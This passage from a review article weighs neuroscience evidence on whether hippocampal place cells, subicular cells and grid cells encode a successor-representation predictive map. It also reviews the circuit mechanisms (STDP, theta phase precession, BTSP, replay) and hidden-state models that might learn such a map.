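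The effects of goals on place fields are harder for the SR to explain. In the SR, a reward can alter place fields only by changing the animal's habits, so the fields should shift gradually as it takes new paths. In a 2001 study by Hollup and colleagues, rats swam one way round a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place field centres, and the segment just before it contained the second most. Stachenfeld and colleagues simulated an animal that lingered near the platform, and found raised activity in the same two segments. However, their model also predicted larger fields near the platform, whereas Hollup's team found fields of about the same size everywhere. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore call the SR an incomplete account of how rewards affect place fields.

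The amount of reward at a goal seems to matter even less. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019), in *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, trained rats to wait two seconds in either of two unmarked zones for food, which then rolled to an unpredictable spot. In some sessions, one zone released three pellets and the other released one. In other sessions, one zone released nothing. The rats preferred the better zone. Their place cells became more active during the wait, even outside their usual fields, but this activity did not depend on how much food was coming.

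This is strong evidence against a place-cell code for value but weaker evidence against the SR, which keeps rewards separate from M. The SR predicts a change only if the rats' routes changed. The rats had to search the whole arena after every wait and could not use the same zone again for five seconds, so their routes may have stayed too varied to have a visible effect.

Other experiments have found information about goals in CA1, a region of the hippocampus where researchers often record place cells. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment in a T-shaped maze in which 15% of CA1 cells reflected the animal's choice and its outcome. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) found that place cells also responded to direction. Each cell's preferred directions converged on a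 point, and these points clustered around the goal and moved when it moved. An SR defined over places alone does not predict this, because its row for a place is the same whichever way the rat is facing.

### Pictures in sequence

If the hippocampus holds a general predictive map, it should also represent sequences with no spatial layout. In a 2017 study by Garvert, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens, people watched a series of pictures whose order followed a random walk through a hidden network. They did not know that the pictures had any structure. Yu, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Do grid codes afford generalization and flexible decision-making?*, report that activity in the participants' hippocampus and entorhinal cortex followed communicability, a measure that adds up the paths of every length between two pictures and gives longer paths less weight, much as the SR does.

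Anna Schapiro and colleagues used a network with several tight clusters and found that pictures from the same cluster produced similar patterns of hippocampal activity. The SR would produce this similarity, but so would a code that predicted only the next picture, because pictures in a cluster mostly lead to one another. The communicability result is better evidence for predictions that reach several steps ahead, but brain imaging averages over very many neurons, so it cannot show whether single cells have fields like the columns of M.

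### A clearer case in the subiculum

The best recent evidence for a predictive map comes from the subiculum, the main output structure of the hippocampus, which receives signals from CA1. Some of its neurons fire along walls and others in corners. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2025) tried to explain both with successor features, using simulated place cells as the features. They used the recorded paths of rats and mice to learn how active each simulated place cell would be in the future. Rodents often run along walls and linger in corners, so the resulting firing fields stretched along walls and into corners. In a square box a metre wide, 6% of the simulated subicular cells counted as corner cells, compared with 7% of the recorded ones.

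The main rival is the boundary vector cell model, in which a neuron fires when there is a wall at a certain distance and direction. Bennett and colleagues report that this model overestimates the proportion of boundary cells in the subiculum by 59 percentage points, while successor features underestimate it by 5.5. The comparison is unfair to the boundary vector model because the researchers counted a cell as a boundary cell if it closely fitted that model, so a population simulated with it automatically qualifies. The real cells' preference for nearby walls, which most of them showed, is more informative. Standard versions of the boundary vector model assume an even spread of preferred distances, whereas successor features explain the preference, since the animals ran close to the walls.

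Bennett and colleagues also tested whether the animals' habits mattered. They trained one set of successor features on real paths and another on random paths with no preference for walls, then measured how well each set matched the overall structure of the recordings.

| Model | Match to subiculum | Match to CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features, real paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Successor features, random paths | 0.86 | 0.87 |
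| Place cells without prediction | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The real paths gave a reliably better match in the subiculum. In CA1, where researchers had usually placed the map, the differences between the models were small enough to be chance, so prediction did not detectably improve the match.

The subiculum and CA1 may differ in how far ahead they predict. A discount factor of γ gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At about ten steps per second, the best-fitting values correspond to horizons of 16–20 seconds for the subiculum but only 1–2 seconds for CA1. With a horizon as short as CA1's, a predictive map is hard to distinguish from a map of the animal's current position.

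Bennett and colleagues also looked for backward skew in open boxes. Subicular fields near walls shifted against the animal's main direction of travel, with a correlation of −0.22. The correlation in CA1 was −0.11 and not statistically significant. However, with these numbers of cells the two correlations do not differ reliably, so the result is poor evidence that CA1 lacks the effect.

The boundary account still has some support. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, reviews the discovery of boundary vector cells, including some with a form of memory. Lever's work with Bennett acknowledges that successor features alone probably cannot explain why boundary cells keep their properties in entirely different rooms. A map built from experienced paths would need new experience in each new room.

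### Locked doors

The most direct challenge to a predictive map in CA1 comes from an experiment that changed little besides the connections between places. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) joined four identical boxes in a square with saloon-type doors that rats could push open. They could lock a door without changing how it looked from the floor. Five rats quickly learned which doors were locked, and pushed them less within the first quarter of a session.

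The place fields stayed the same. Maps recorded before and after a change of locks matched each other at least as well as maps from two sessions with every door open. Of 56 cells with fields near a door that had been locked on both sides, only 3 changed in a way that could reflect the new connections.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could have been. It treats each box as one state, assumes the rat leaves through any unlocked door at random, and sets γ at 0.5 per move. With all the doors open, a cell for one box fires at 0.33 in an adjacent box. After the experimenter locks the door between them, the rat has to go round through the other two boxes, and the cell's firing in the adjacent box falls to 0.04.

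The predicted effect of locking a door would actually be smaller, because rats usually foraged in the goal box for at least 30 seconds. A map with a horizon of 1–2 seconds would rarely reach into the next box, so a locked door would affect the map only near the door. Duvelle and colleagues found no effect even within 25 centimetres of the doors, but they mainly analysed periods of foraging, when the rats had little reason to leave the box. They suggest that the SR might work better when animals repeat the same routes.

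The 2024 preprint *The predictive structure of navigation determines mouse CA1 representational structure* points to the same conclusion, based on mice that repeatedly travelled through an environment with several compartments. If repetition explains the difference, CA1 reflects frequently travelled routes and does not store everything a rat knows about which places connect.

The timing of place-cell activity may reflect the knowledge about locked doors. During replay, place cells fire in rapid sequence, as if tracing a path. De Cothi and colleagues note evidence that when the layout changes, these paths follow the new one, which would fit planning with single steps better than a stored long-range map.

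### How much comes from the senses

A place field could get its shape from what the animal senses. In the original boundary vector model, place cells combine signals about walls at several distances and directions. *Identifying representational structure in CA1 to benchmark theoretical models of cognitive mapping* (Lee, Keinath and colleagues, 2024) compared such models with others on recordings of 5,413 CA1 neurons. Mice explored a square box in ten shapes, made by blocking off different parts with extra walls. The place fields changed with the box's shape in much the same way across mice, and models based on the distance and direction of nearby walls predicted the changes.

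Sensory input and prediction can work together. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, had already built an SR from boundary signals, and their model accounted well for how place and grid fields respond to stretched rooms and new barriers. According to Bennett and colleagues, successor features built from boundary signals also explained Lee's recordings better than those built from place cells. It is hard to tell how much prediction adds to the boundary signals, and it can add little when animals freely explore an open box.

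Stachenfeld and colleagues attributed the crowding of place fields near important places to the animal's habits, but it may also come from sensory input. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that the place fields of mice crowded around a light that served as a predictive cue. When the experimenters silenced part of the entorhinal input near the light, the crowding disappeared.

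*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) presents a model that separates the two influences. One layer turns entorhinal signals into place fields, and the next learns successor features from those fields. When the simulated animal moved mostly upwards, fields in the predictive layer skewed downwards by an average of 13 centimetres. Fields in the earlier layer skewed by an average of 3 centimetres, in random directions.

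Crowding, by contrast, already appeared in the layer without predictions. When Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki moved the reward from near the end of a four-metre track to the middle, place fields gathered around the new location. They had given the model input cells that fire just before and after a reward, so this shows only that such inputs would be enough to produce crowding. But it means crowding near a goal is not good evidence for a successor representation. The simulated animal did take longer to learn to reach a goal without the predictive layer.

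### Grids that are not hexagonal

The eigenvector theory fits real grids best where they become irregular. Both real and simulated grid patterns differ more between the two halves of a trapezoidal room than between the two halves of a square one. In a hairpin maze, both break into pieces that repeat in alternate arms.

Carpenter, Manson and colleagues (2015), in *Grid Cells Form a Global Representation of Connected Environments*, recorded from rats in two connected, identical-looking compartments. At first the grid pattern repeated in each compartment, but over several days it became a single pattern across both. Carpenter's team took this as a sign that grid cells tend towards a uniform coordinate system. Stachenfeld and colleagues argue that the rats were learning how the compartments connect. Their simulation also reproduced a loss of regularity as the patterns merged, which fits poorly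 with the idea of a uniform system.

The theory explains the ordinary hexagonal grid less well. In a rectangular room, eigenvectors can have one spacing along the long walls and another along the short ones, whereas real grids usually have about the same spacing in every direction. In 2015 Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues studied closely related patterns, and obtained more hexagonal ones by forbidding negative values during the calculation and relaxing the requirement that the patterns be orthogonal. Stachenfeld and colleagues accept that their theory needs extra constraints of this kind. But Dordek's patterns came from ordinary round place fields that involved no prediction, so a hexagonal grid is not evidence that the grid derives from an SR.

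Other theories derive the grid pattern from path integration, or treat it as a general template for how things relate. Yu and colleagues point out that a template would let an animal infer a shortcut between places even if it had never travelled from one to the other, whereas standard SR learning depends on the transitions it has experienced.

### Telling a prediction from a position

A neuron that responds to position, speed and heading can look like an SR cell, because a change in an animal's future usually changes its present behaviour too. A better test would keep the present the same and change what happens a second or two later. For example, a rat could run along a corridor to a junction where a door opens to the left or the right only after the rat arrives. Suppose the left door opens on 90% of runs for several days, and then on 10%. With γ = 0.9, an SR cell for a place in the left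 arm should fire at 0.73 when the rat is in the corridor two steps away, and eventually fall to 0.08 after the switch. If the rat ran the same way throughout, the firing of a cell that coded only position and behaviour should not change.

| Observation | If cells hold an SR | If cells respond to position and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The likely next places change, but movement and surroundings do not | Firing changes before the junction | Firing stays the same |
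| The rat finds a new barrier far along its route | Fields near the barrier change first, and earlier ones follow with practice | Fields change only where the rat senses the barrier or moves differently |
| Experimenters measure skew and the effect of a barrier in the same cells | One discount factor fits both | The two need not be related |

The last comparison would be especially useful, because modellers have generally been free to choose a discount factor that suits each experiment.

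Experimenters also need to separate a cell's predictions from its memory of the route so far. In *Hippocampal CA1 neuronal ensembles efficiently discriminate routes during foraging- and homing-like task*, Altamira-Camacho, Lopez-Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) imaged CA1 while mice searched for water and returned home, and found that activity differed between routes that overlapped. A successor representation (SR) over places cannot produce this difference, because it has only one row for each place. Its states would also have to include the route.

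## How hippocampal circuits could learn a predictive map

If the hippocampus holds a successor representation (SR), its neurons need some way to learn it. The standard temporal-difference rule corrects each entry of the SR matrix M by that entry's own error, and recent models such as Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki's still apply this rule directly. It is hard to see how neurons could do the same, because dopamine neurons appear to broadcast one error about reward to many cells at once, while an SR for 50 places needs 2,500 separate errors about places.

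To learn a predictive map, a circuit would need cells that fire in the order the animal visits places, connections that change according to that order, and a way to set how far ahead it predicts. Most proposals involve CA3, a region whose neurons excite one another and send signals to CA1.

They also tend to rely on spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. In many versions, it weakens if they fire in the opposite order. Some evidence suggests that changes of this general kind matter. The 2012 paper *Functional Differences in the Backward Shifts of CA1 and CA3 Place Fields* notes that place fields shift backwards only if NMDA receptors, which help connections strengthen, are working. But STDP links spikes tens of milliseconds apart, whereas a rat takes seconds to run from one place field to another.

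### One place at a time

In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) bridge this gap with a chain of small steps. Their simulated track has four places, each with one CA3 cell and one CA1 cell. When the animal enters a place, an outside input makes that place's CA3 cell fire, and slightly later another input activates its CA1 cell. Each CA3 cell also excites CA1 cells through learned connections. A connection strengthens when its CA3 cell fires shortly before its CA1 cell. It weakens every time the CA3 cell fires, in proportion to its current strength.

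Suppose the animal always runs from place 1 to place 4. The connection from CA3 cell 4 to CA1 cell 4 strengthens first, because the inputs activate both cells. As the animal moves from place 3 to place 4, CA3 cell 4 starts driving CA1 cell 4 just after CA3 cell 3 stops firing, so the connection from CA3 cell 3 to CA1 cell 4 strengthens too. CA3 cell 3 can then drive CA1 cell 4 by itself. This lets the connection from CA3 cell 2 to CA1 cell 4 strengthen, and so on back to the start.

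Bono and colleagues proved that the connections end up with the strengths in M. No outside error signal is necessary, because the weakening at each connection depends on the prediction it already makes. The rule is a form of temporal-difference learning in which λ, the share of learning that depends on traces of earlier states, satisfies

λγ = e^(−T/τ)

where T is the time the animal spends in each place and τ is the length of the plasticity window, 60 milliseconds in the simulations. At 100 milliseconds per place, γ was 0.89 and λ was 0.21. At a second per place, λ would be almost zero, so the network would learn almost entirely by one-step updating.

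The discount factor, γ, also depends on the neurons' firing rates and on T. The longer the animal stays in a place, the more the network discounts whatever comes next. Experimenters could test this by slowing an animal at one point on its route, which should change the place fields around that point in a predictable way.

The mechanism needs many repetitions and an unbroken chain of active cells between the two places it links. The simulated places also do not overlap, whereas a real rat is usually inside several place fields at once. When fields overlap, the order of individual spikes is a poor guide to the order of the places unless there is some extra timing signal.

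### Sweeps that compress a journey

The hippocampus may have such a signal in theta, a rhythm of about eight to ten cycles per second. As a rat crosses a place cell's field, the cell fires earlier in each successive theta cycle, an effect called phase precession. Within one cycle, the active cells therefore fire in the order of their fields along the rat's path, from just behind the rat to just ahead. This "theta sweep" compresses part of the journey into about a tenth of a second, short enough for STDP.

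George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, tested whether this would be enough. They simulated 50 CA3 cells with overlapping fields on a five-metre loop, which the animal ran in one direction for 30 minutes. The learned connections to CA1 explained 87% of the variance in a matrix learned by the temporal-difference rule from the same runs. Without phase precession, the connections explained 63%, no longer reflected the direction of travel, and took 11.5 minutes instead of 2.5 to reach a 50% match. *Synaptic learning rules for sequence learning* likewise found that phase precession can make changes in connections ten times larger.

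We can roughly estimate how far ahead this mechanism could predict. If a rat moves at 0.15 metres per second and the sweeps move ahead of it at 5 metres per second, they compress the journey about 34-fold. A plasticity window of 35 milliseconds then corresponds to about 1.2 seconds of running. George and colleagues estimate 1.1 seconds, with an uncertainty larger than the estimate. Both estimates are close to the 1–2 second horizon that Bennett and colleagues inferred for CA1, but far short of the 16–20 seconds they inferred for the subiculum.

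This mechanism fails at very long horizons because it links cells directly and cannot build a distant prediction out of nearer ones. Cells with larger fields can predict further ahead. But when George and colleagues let cells with large and small fields connect freely, the large fields dominated and all the predictions became equally coarse. Keeping the sizes separate solved the problem. In the real hippocampus, field size increases gradually from one end to the other, which may separate large and small fields in a similar way.

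The model predicts that disrupting theta on a new track should prevent place fields from skewing backwards, while fields on a familiar track should stay skewed. George and colleagues knew of no direct test. When theta is disrupted in familiar places, place cells can keep firing in roughly the right spots, but rodents still have trouble reaching a goal they had learned. Theta therefore probably does more than help the hippocampus learn the map.

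### Storing single steps and computing the rest

Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, use the connections among CA3 cells to store the single-step transition matrix T, and the network's activity computes M. An input activates the cell for the current place, which excites the cells for likely next places, which excite the cells for places after those. The network's gain scales the activity at each step and serves as γ.

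When the rat is at A on the earlier one-way track from A to E, a gain of 0.5 reproduces the first row of the SR table, and the activity for E is 0.06. Raising the gain to 0.9 increases that activity to 0.66 with the same connections. The animal could therefore look further ahead without learning anything new.

To learn T, the network changes the connection from cell j to cell i by

ΔJᵢⱼ = η xⱼ(t − 1) [xᵢ(t) − Σₖ Jᵢₖ xₖ(t − 1)]

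where x is a cell's activity and η is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the receiving cell's activity minus what its inputs predicted one step earlier. All this information is available at the receiving cell. With a learning rate that starts high and falls as a cell becomes more active over time, a simulated place field appeared in one lap and then gradually skewed backwards.

Because the cells excite one another, their activity can grow out of control. In the simplest version, learning failed when the gain exceeded 0.6. Capping the cells' responses raised this limit to about 0.8. Fang and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus could learn at low gain and raise it only to make predictions, perhaps using the chemical messenger acetylcholine to change the gain. Errors also compound from one step to the next. If the network stored each certain step on the track as only 90% likely,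 its prediction of E from A would be 34% too low.

Such a network would also do better on revaluation tests than a learner that stores M. After the experimenter swapped the routes in the two chains, it would have to relearn only the steps out of states 3 and 4. Its predictions from states 1 and 2 would then be correct the next time it computed them. If the hippocampus works this way, the difficulty people have with changed routes needs another explanation, such as slow relearning of the steps. Like any learner that recalculates M from T, the network would still fail policy revaluation.

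Fang and colleagues compared the network with recordings from tufted titmice, small birds that store food. The network matched the size and number of the birds' place fields much better than a feedforward network that learned M directly. But they had searched for the inputs that gave the best match, and changing the gain barely changed the match. If anything, predicting further ahead made it slightly worse. The comparison therefore favours a recurrent circuit but is poor evidence that the birds' cells make predictions.

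### When the rule ignores order

Some experiments suggest that connections among CA3 cells strengthen whenever two cells fire close together, whichever fires first. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, worked out that a network with such a symmetric rule would still learn an SR, but for transitions averaged over both directions of time. If a rat always runs clockwise round a loop, the network learns the same map as it would for a rat equally likely to run either way.

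This misrepresents the rat's habits, but it can help when a goal moves. Suppose a loop has five places, A to E, the rat has only ever run clockwise, and γ = 0.5. When the rat is at C, a pellet appears at A, and the shorter way there is back through B. Under an order-sensitive rule, B has a value of only 0.06, because the rat would expect to run nearly all the way round from B to reach A. D has a value of 0.26, so the rat takes the longer way. Under a symmetric rule, B has a value of 0.32 and D has a value of 0.11, so the rat turns back.

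Keck and colleagues found the same advantage in simulated mazes. Agents first learned to reach one target. The target then moved, and they could relearn the reward but not the map. Agents with symmetric maps took fewer steps on average, even when new barriers blocked some paths. They did worse in an environment with one-way routes. Their initial learning was also more variable, especially at low learning rates.

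The symmetric rule could explain why place fields shift less in CA3 than in CA1. *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience* reports that half of CA1 place fields shifted significantly, mostly backwards, as mice ran along a track, compared with a third in CA3. Keck and colleagues' model reproduced the smaller shift in CA3 only when CA3 used the symmetric rule. However, many of the fields that shifted on the first day moved back towards their original positions on the second. A map that simply accumulated predictions would not do that, so some other process must also be involved.

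### Replay as training data

Replay can repair an SR after a change, as in SR-Dyna. In Bono and colleagues' network, it can also help build the map initially. Replayed places follow one another so quickly that a whole path fits within the plasticity window. At about 7 milliseconds per place, λ rises to 1 and the network learns from complete paths, without relying on its existing predictions.

This is useful in a new environment, where those predictions are poor. But estimates based on whole paths fluctuate because paths vary, and one-step updating eventually gives steadier estimates. In a simulation with random movement, the network learned quickly and ended with a small error when replay was frequent at first and then tapered off. Animals also replay more in new environments, though Bono and colleagues acknowledge that other accounts, including model-based planning, could explain this too.

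Replay can also help an animal learn about paths it has avoided. Bono and colleagues simulated a track with a shock at one end, based on an experiment in which rats learned to stay away from the shock. Whenever the simulated animal entered the dark half of the track, one version of the model replayed the path from there to the shock. That version soon avoided the dark half, while a version without replay kept exploring much of it, even with twice as many updates.

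The replayed paths all ended in a shock, so the network learned to predict shocks more often than the animal's actual movements justified. This inaccuracy made the map useful here. The content of replay may therefore matter as much as its frequency. The model includes only forward replay, but real place cells also replay paths in reverse. Keck and colleagues point out that equal amounts of both would produce a symmetric map even if the learning rule were sensitive to order.

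### Place fields that form in one lap

Behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) can link events seconds apart without theta sweeps, replay or a chain of intermediate cells. In BTSP, a long electrical signal in a CA1 cell, called a plateau potential, changes the strength of inputs that were active within a few seconds of it. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* stresses that the change depends on when CA3 cells fire relative to a signal from the entorhinal cortex, not on when the CA1 cell fires.

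The resulting field begins before the place where the plateau occurred, so it looks predictive. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that previously silent cells in mice acquired fields in a single lap, as expected from BTSP. BTSP can also weaken connections, and *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that it could move an existing field within a few trials.

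An SR depends on how often the animal takes each route, which a cell cannot learn from a single lap. If a rat turns left on only 10% of runs, an SR cell for the left arm should fire weakly before the junction, but a field that formed during one left turn would not necessarily be weak there. Bono and colleagues suggest that BTSP could create new fields and STDP could then adjust them over many runs.

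### Reward cells that shift over weeks

Until recently, little was known about how these changes develop over weeks. Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus*, imaged CA1 in seven mice as they learned a memory task. A square lit up on a touchscreen, and the mouse touched it. After a delay of at least two seconds, the mouse saw that square and a new one, and had to touch the new one to earn milkshake at the other end of the box. When a mouse did well, the researchers lengthened the delay, which helped them separate the effects of experience from those of performance.

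They recorded about 500 neurons per session. As the weeks passed, the cells' combined activity carried less information about when the mouse was drinking, and the proportion of reward cells fell. Both declines tracked the number of sessions more closely than the mouse's accuracy, and differences in delay or running speed did not explain the decline in reward coding. Meanwhile, the activity carried more information about the moment of choice and the run to the milkshake, and more cells responded to each.

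Some individual cells changed what they responded to. The researchers tracked 1,814 neurons, including 225 reward cells, across sessions in six of the mice. Of the reward cells, 47 (21%) shifted their peak activity backwards in time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Forward shifts stayed at the chance level. Of the 47 cells, 28 shifted far enough to count as choice or approach cells in later sessions. The shift weakened when the researchers deliberately mixed up the identities of neighbouring cells, so poor tracking is unlikely to have produced it. But most reward cells showed no detectable backward shift, and many cells of all types became less active.

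Yaghoubi and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with a model that learns value by temporal-difference learning. It has 1,000 place cells along a short track, and each cell contributes to an estimate of future reward. The model adjusts these contributions and also moves the centre of each cell's field, cᵢ, by

Δcᵢ ∝ δ wᵢ φᵢ(s) (s − cᵢ)

where δ is the temporal-difference error, wᵢ is the cell's contribution to the value estimate, and φᵢ(s) is its activity when the animal is at s. If reward is better than expected and the cell's contribution is positive, its field moves towards the animal's current position. At first the error is largest at the reward, so fields gather there. As the model learns to expect the reward, the error moves to earlier points on the track and the fields follow. They stayed at the reward when γ was below 0.1.

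This model learns value, not an SR, so the experiment supports predictive coding in the hippocampus but not the SR specifically. The falling number of reward cells may even count against the SR. Yaghoubi and colleagues note that an SR can also shift fields backwards but tends to maintain or increase their density at the reward.

Their model must also account for Duvelle and colleagues' finding that place cells in their rats were insensitive to the amount of food on offer. In the mice, approach cells responded differently to the full reward than to a smaller one, but the two rewards differed in more than size, because the smaller one came during the delay and on only a third of trials. A clearer test would change the amount of milkshake while keeping the mouse's movements the same. In the value model, the resulting errors should move the fields, whereas an SR over places should not change.

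### Telling the mechanisms apart

A finished map reveals little about how an animal learned it because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, one-step updating and eligibility traces can lead to the same SR and differ mainly during learning. They found that people rely strongly on traces. This does not fit Bono and colleagues' network if the network learns only at the pace of behaviour, though replay or theta sweeps between cues could raise λ.

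Experiments that interfere with learning should be more informative, because each mechanism depends on something different.

| Mechanism | What sets the horizon | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues' chain of steps | Time in each place, firing rates and plasticity | Keeping the animal longer in one place weakens predictions that pass through it |
| George and colleagues' theta sweeps | Field size and compression by the sweeps | Disrupting theta on a new track prevents backward skew |
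| Fang and colleagues' recurrent network | Gain | Raising the gain lengthens predictions at once, without more practice |
| BTSP | Timing of inputs and plateau potentials | One plateau creates a field in a single lap, and faster running makes it wider |

Several of these mechanisms could operate together, so blocking one might only slow learning. Changing a distant part of a familiar route would help to distinguish whether a circuit stores long-range predictions or single steps. Only a network that stores single steps, like Fang and colleagues', would correct the predictions it makes at the start of the route without more runs or replay. Experimenters would therefore have to record or block replay between the change and the test.

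## Evidence that the hippocampus learns hidden task states

A successor representation (SR) based only on what an animal can see averages the futures of places that look alike. If those places require different actions, the animal needs a separate internal state for each. Recordings show such states forming in the hippocampus as mice learn, and mice with damage to one part of it are worse at working out which hidden situation they are in.

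### How a clone model splits a state

George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) proposed the clone-structured causal graph, which they called a "cognitive" graph, in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*. It is a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states follow one another with certain probabilities and each state produces an observation. An ordinary hidden Markov model has to learn both the transitions between states and the observations each state produces. In the clone model, each hidden state's observation is fixed, so the model only has to learn the transitions. Several hidden states, called clones, can share the same observation. If the animal can act, the model learns separate transitions for each action.

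For example, an animal might run equally often on two tracks. On one, it passes cue A, then a grey stretch, and then finds water. On the other, it passes cue B, then an identical grey stretch, and finds nothing. A model that represents both grey stretches as the same state predicts water with a probability of one half, whichever cue the animal passed.

Suppose the grey stretch has two clones instead. At the start, cue A leads to clone 1 with a probability of 0.6 and to clone 2 with a probability of 0.4, cue B does the reverse, and both clones lead to water half the time. The model then improves its transitions by expectation maximisation, which repeats two steps:

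1. For each run, it calculates how probable it is that the animal was in each clone, given the present transitions and everything the animal observed before and after the grey stretch.
2. It treats those probabilities as fractional counts of visits, and resets each transition to match the counts.

In the first round, clone 1 gets 60% of the visits on the track with water and 40% of those on the dry track, so its probability of leading to water rises to 0.6. In the second round, the cue and the water each favour clone 1 on the wet track by 1.5 to 1, which combines to 2.25 to 1, and the split keeps growing in later rounds.

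| Rounds | Chance that A leads to clone 1 | Chance that clone 1 leads to water | Predicted chance of water after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The two clones have to start slightly different, because identical clones would stay identical. A longer grey stretch needs more clones. If it takes three steps to cross, the model needs six clones, three for each track, because it has to represent which cue the animal saw at every step. Once the tracks rejoin and nothing further depends on the cue, one set of clones is enough for both. The method doesn't always find the smallest solution, and some of George and colleagues' learned maps contained redundant clones.

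Tying each state to a single observation saves a lot of calculation. A model with eight observations and 100 clones of each has 800 states, so an ordinary hidden Markov model of that size would have to consider 800 × 800 = 640,000 transitions at every step. In the clone model, each observation narrows the possible states to its 100 clones, so only 100 × 100 = 10,000 transitions need to be considered between one observation and the next.

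George and colleagues tested the model in a simulated room with 48 places but only four floor colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, it had recovered the room's layout without any information about position. In a larger, mostly uniform room, it could not distinguish some places in the middle.

The model learns its hidden states and plans with single-step transitions between them. This makes it a model-based learner, so it can plan around a newly blocked route.

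### Reusing a structure in a new place

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) introduced the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which is mainly a model of how structure learned in one place carries over to another. Someone who understands family trees and hears that Emily is Bob's daughter can immediately work out how she is related to the rest of Bob's family. Similarly, an animal that knows how space works can infer that going equal distances south, east, north and west will bring it back to where it started.

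The machine slowly learns the rules that many environments share, and Whittington and colleagues assign this knowledge to the entorhinal cortex. Separately, it quickly stores what it finds at each position in a new environment, and they assign these memories to the hippocampus. Once it has learned the rules, it only has to visit each place once to infer the links between places, without trying every path. In one of their examples, 18 steps are enough to infer 42 links.

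In a 2020 experiment by Chen Sun and others, mice earned a reward after every fourth lap of a track. Some hippocampal cells fired mainly on one of the four laps, although all the laps looked the same. The clone model and the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine can both explain this result. In the clone model, each lap has its own clones. In the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, the structural code covers a cycle of four laps, and the hippocampus combines it with what the animal sees.

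Whittington and colleagues also found some support for a less obvious prediction. Place cells' preferred locations usually seem to change at random when an animal enters a different room, but the machine implies that place cells should keep some of their relationship to the grid cells. In recordings from rats and mice, a grid cell's activity at a place cell's preferred location in one environment was correlated with the same grid cell's activity at the place cell's new location in another, with correlations of about 0.3 in both species.

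The clone model can also reuse structure. George and colleagues kept its transitions fixed and let it relearn only what each state looked like in an unfamiliar room. After 20 observations from the edge of the room, it could plan a shortcut through the middle. But the new room had exactly the same layout as the old one, so this transfer was easier than applying general rules to rooms of different sizes.

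### Cells that split a shared path

In 2000 two teams described hippocampal cells that behaved somewhat like clones. Their rats ran mazes in which different routes shared a stretch, such as a figure-of-eight maze where the rat runs up a central stem and alternates between turning left and right. Many cells, now called splitter cells, fired differently on the shared stretch depending on where the rat had come from or where it would go next. Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023) report in *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal* that splitter cells typically make up between 10% and 60% of the place cells active on a shared stretch.

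An SR over places cannot produce splitter cells. If a rat alternates perfectly between the left and right arms, each arm follows the stem half the time. With γ = 0.9, the entry for each arm one step before the turn is therefore 0.45 on every run, counting only the coming visit. A learner with separate states for "stem, after the left arm" and "stem, after the right arm" would have entries of 0.9 for the arm it is about to enter and 0 for the other. George and colleagues' model learned separate clones for the stem of such a maze.

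A fading memory could also make hippocampal cells fire differently on the stem in the two kinds of run, without any inference about hidden states. A rat that has just come from the left arm might still have a trace of that memory, which the hippocampus combines with the rat's present position. The difference in firing should then be largest at the bottom of the stem and shrink as the rat moves up it. If the cells instead represent a hidden state such as "left arm rewarded", the difference should stay the same along the whole stem.

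Duvelle and colleagues' review concludes that neither account is enough. The signal fades with time, as a trace would, but it also depends on the task and on how the rats learned it, which is easier to explain with hidden states. For example, several studies that used barriers to force rats to alternate during training later found many splitter cells, while many studies without such barriers found few.

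Splitter cells can also be present when the animal does not need them. In one experiment described in the review, 41–44% of the place cells on the stem were splitter cells when rats alternated without a pause, a task they can perform without the hippocampus. When the experimenters added a delay before each run, the rats needed the hippocampus, yet the share of splitter cells fell to 4–15%. However, cells did distinguish the two kinds of trial during the delay. Perhaps the hippocampus keeps track of the last turn during the delay, and another region has taken over the decision by the time the rat runs.

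### Watching the states form

In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) followed the same cells while 11 mice learned two nearly identical tracks. Each mouse ran on a floating ball, with its head held still, through a virtual corridor 2.3 metres long. A pattern on the walls near the start showed which of two reward zones, near or far, would have water. The tracks otherwise looked the same, and much of the corridor was plain grey.

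After the first few sessions, a mouse received water only if it licked in the correct zone, though licking elsewhere carried no penalty. The researchers imaged about 4,700 CA1 cells per session and tracked about 4,000 cells in each mouse across days or weeks.

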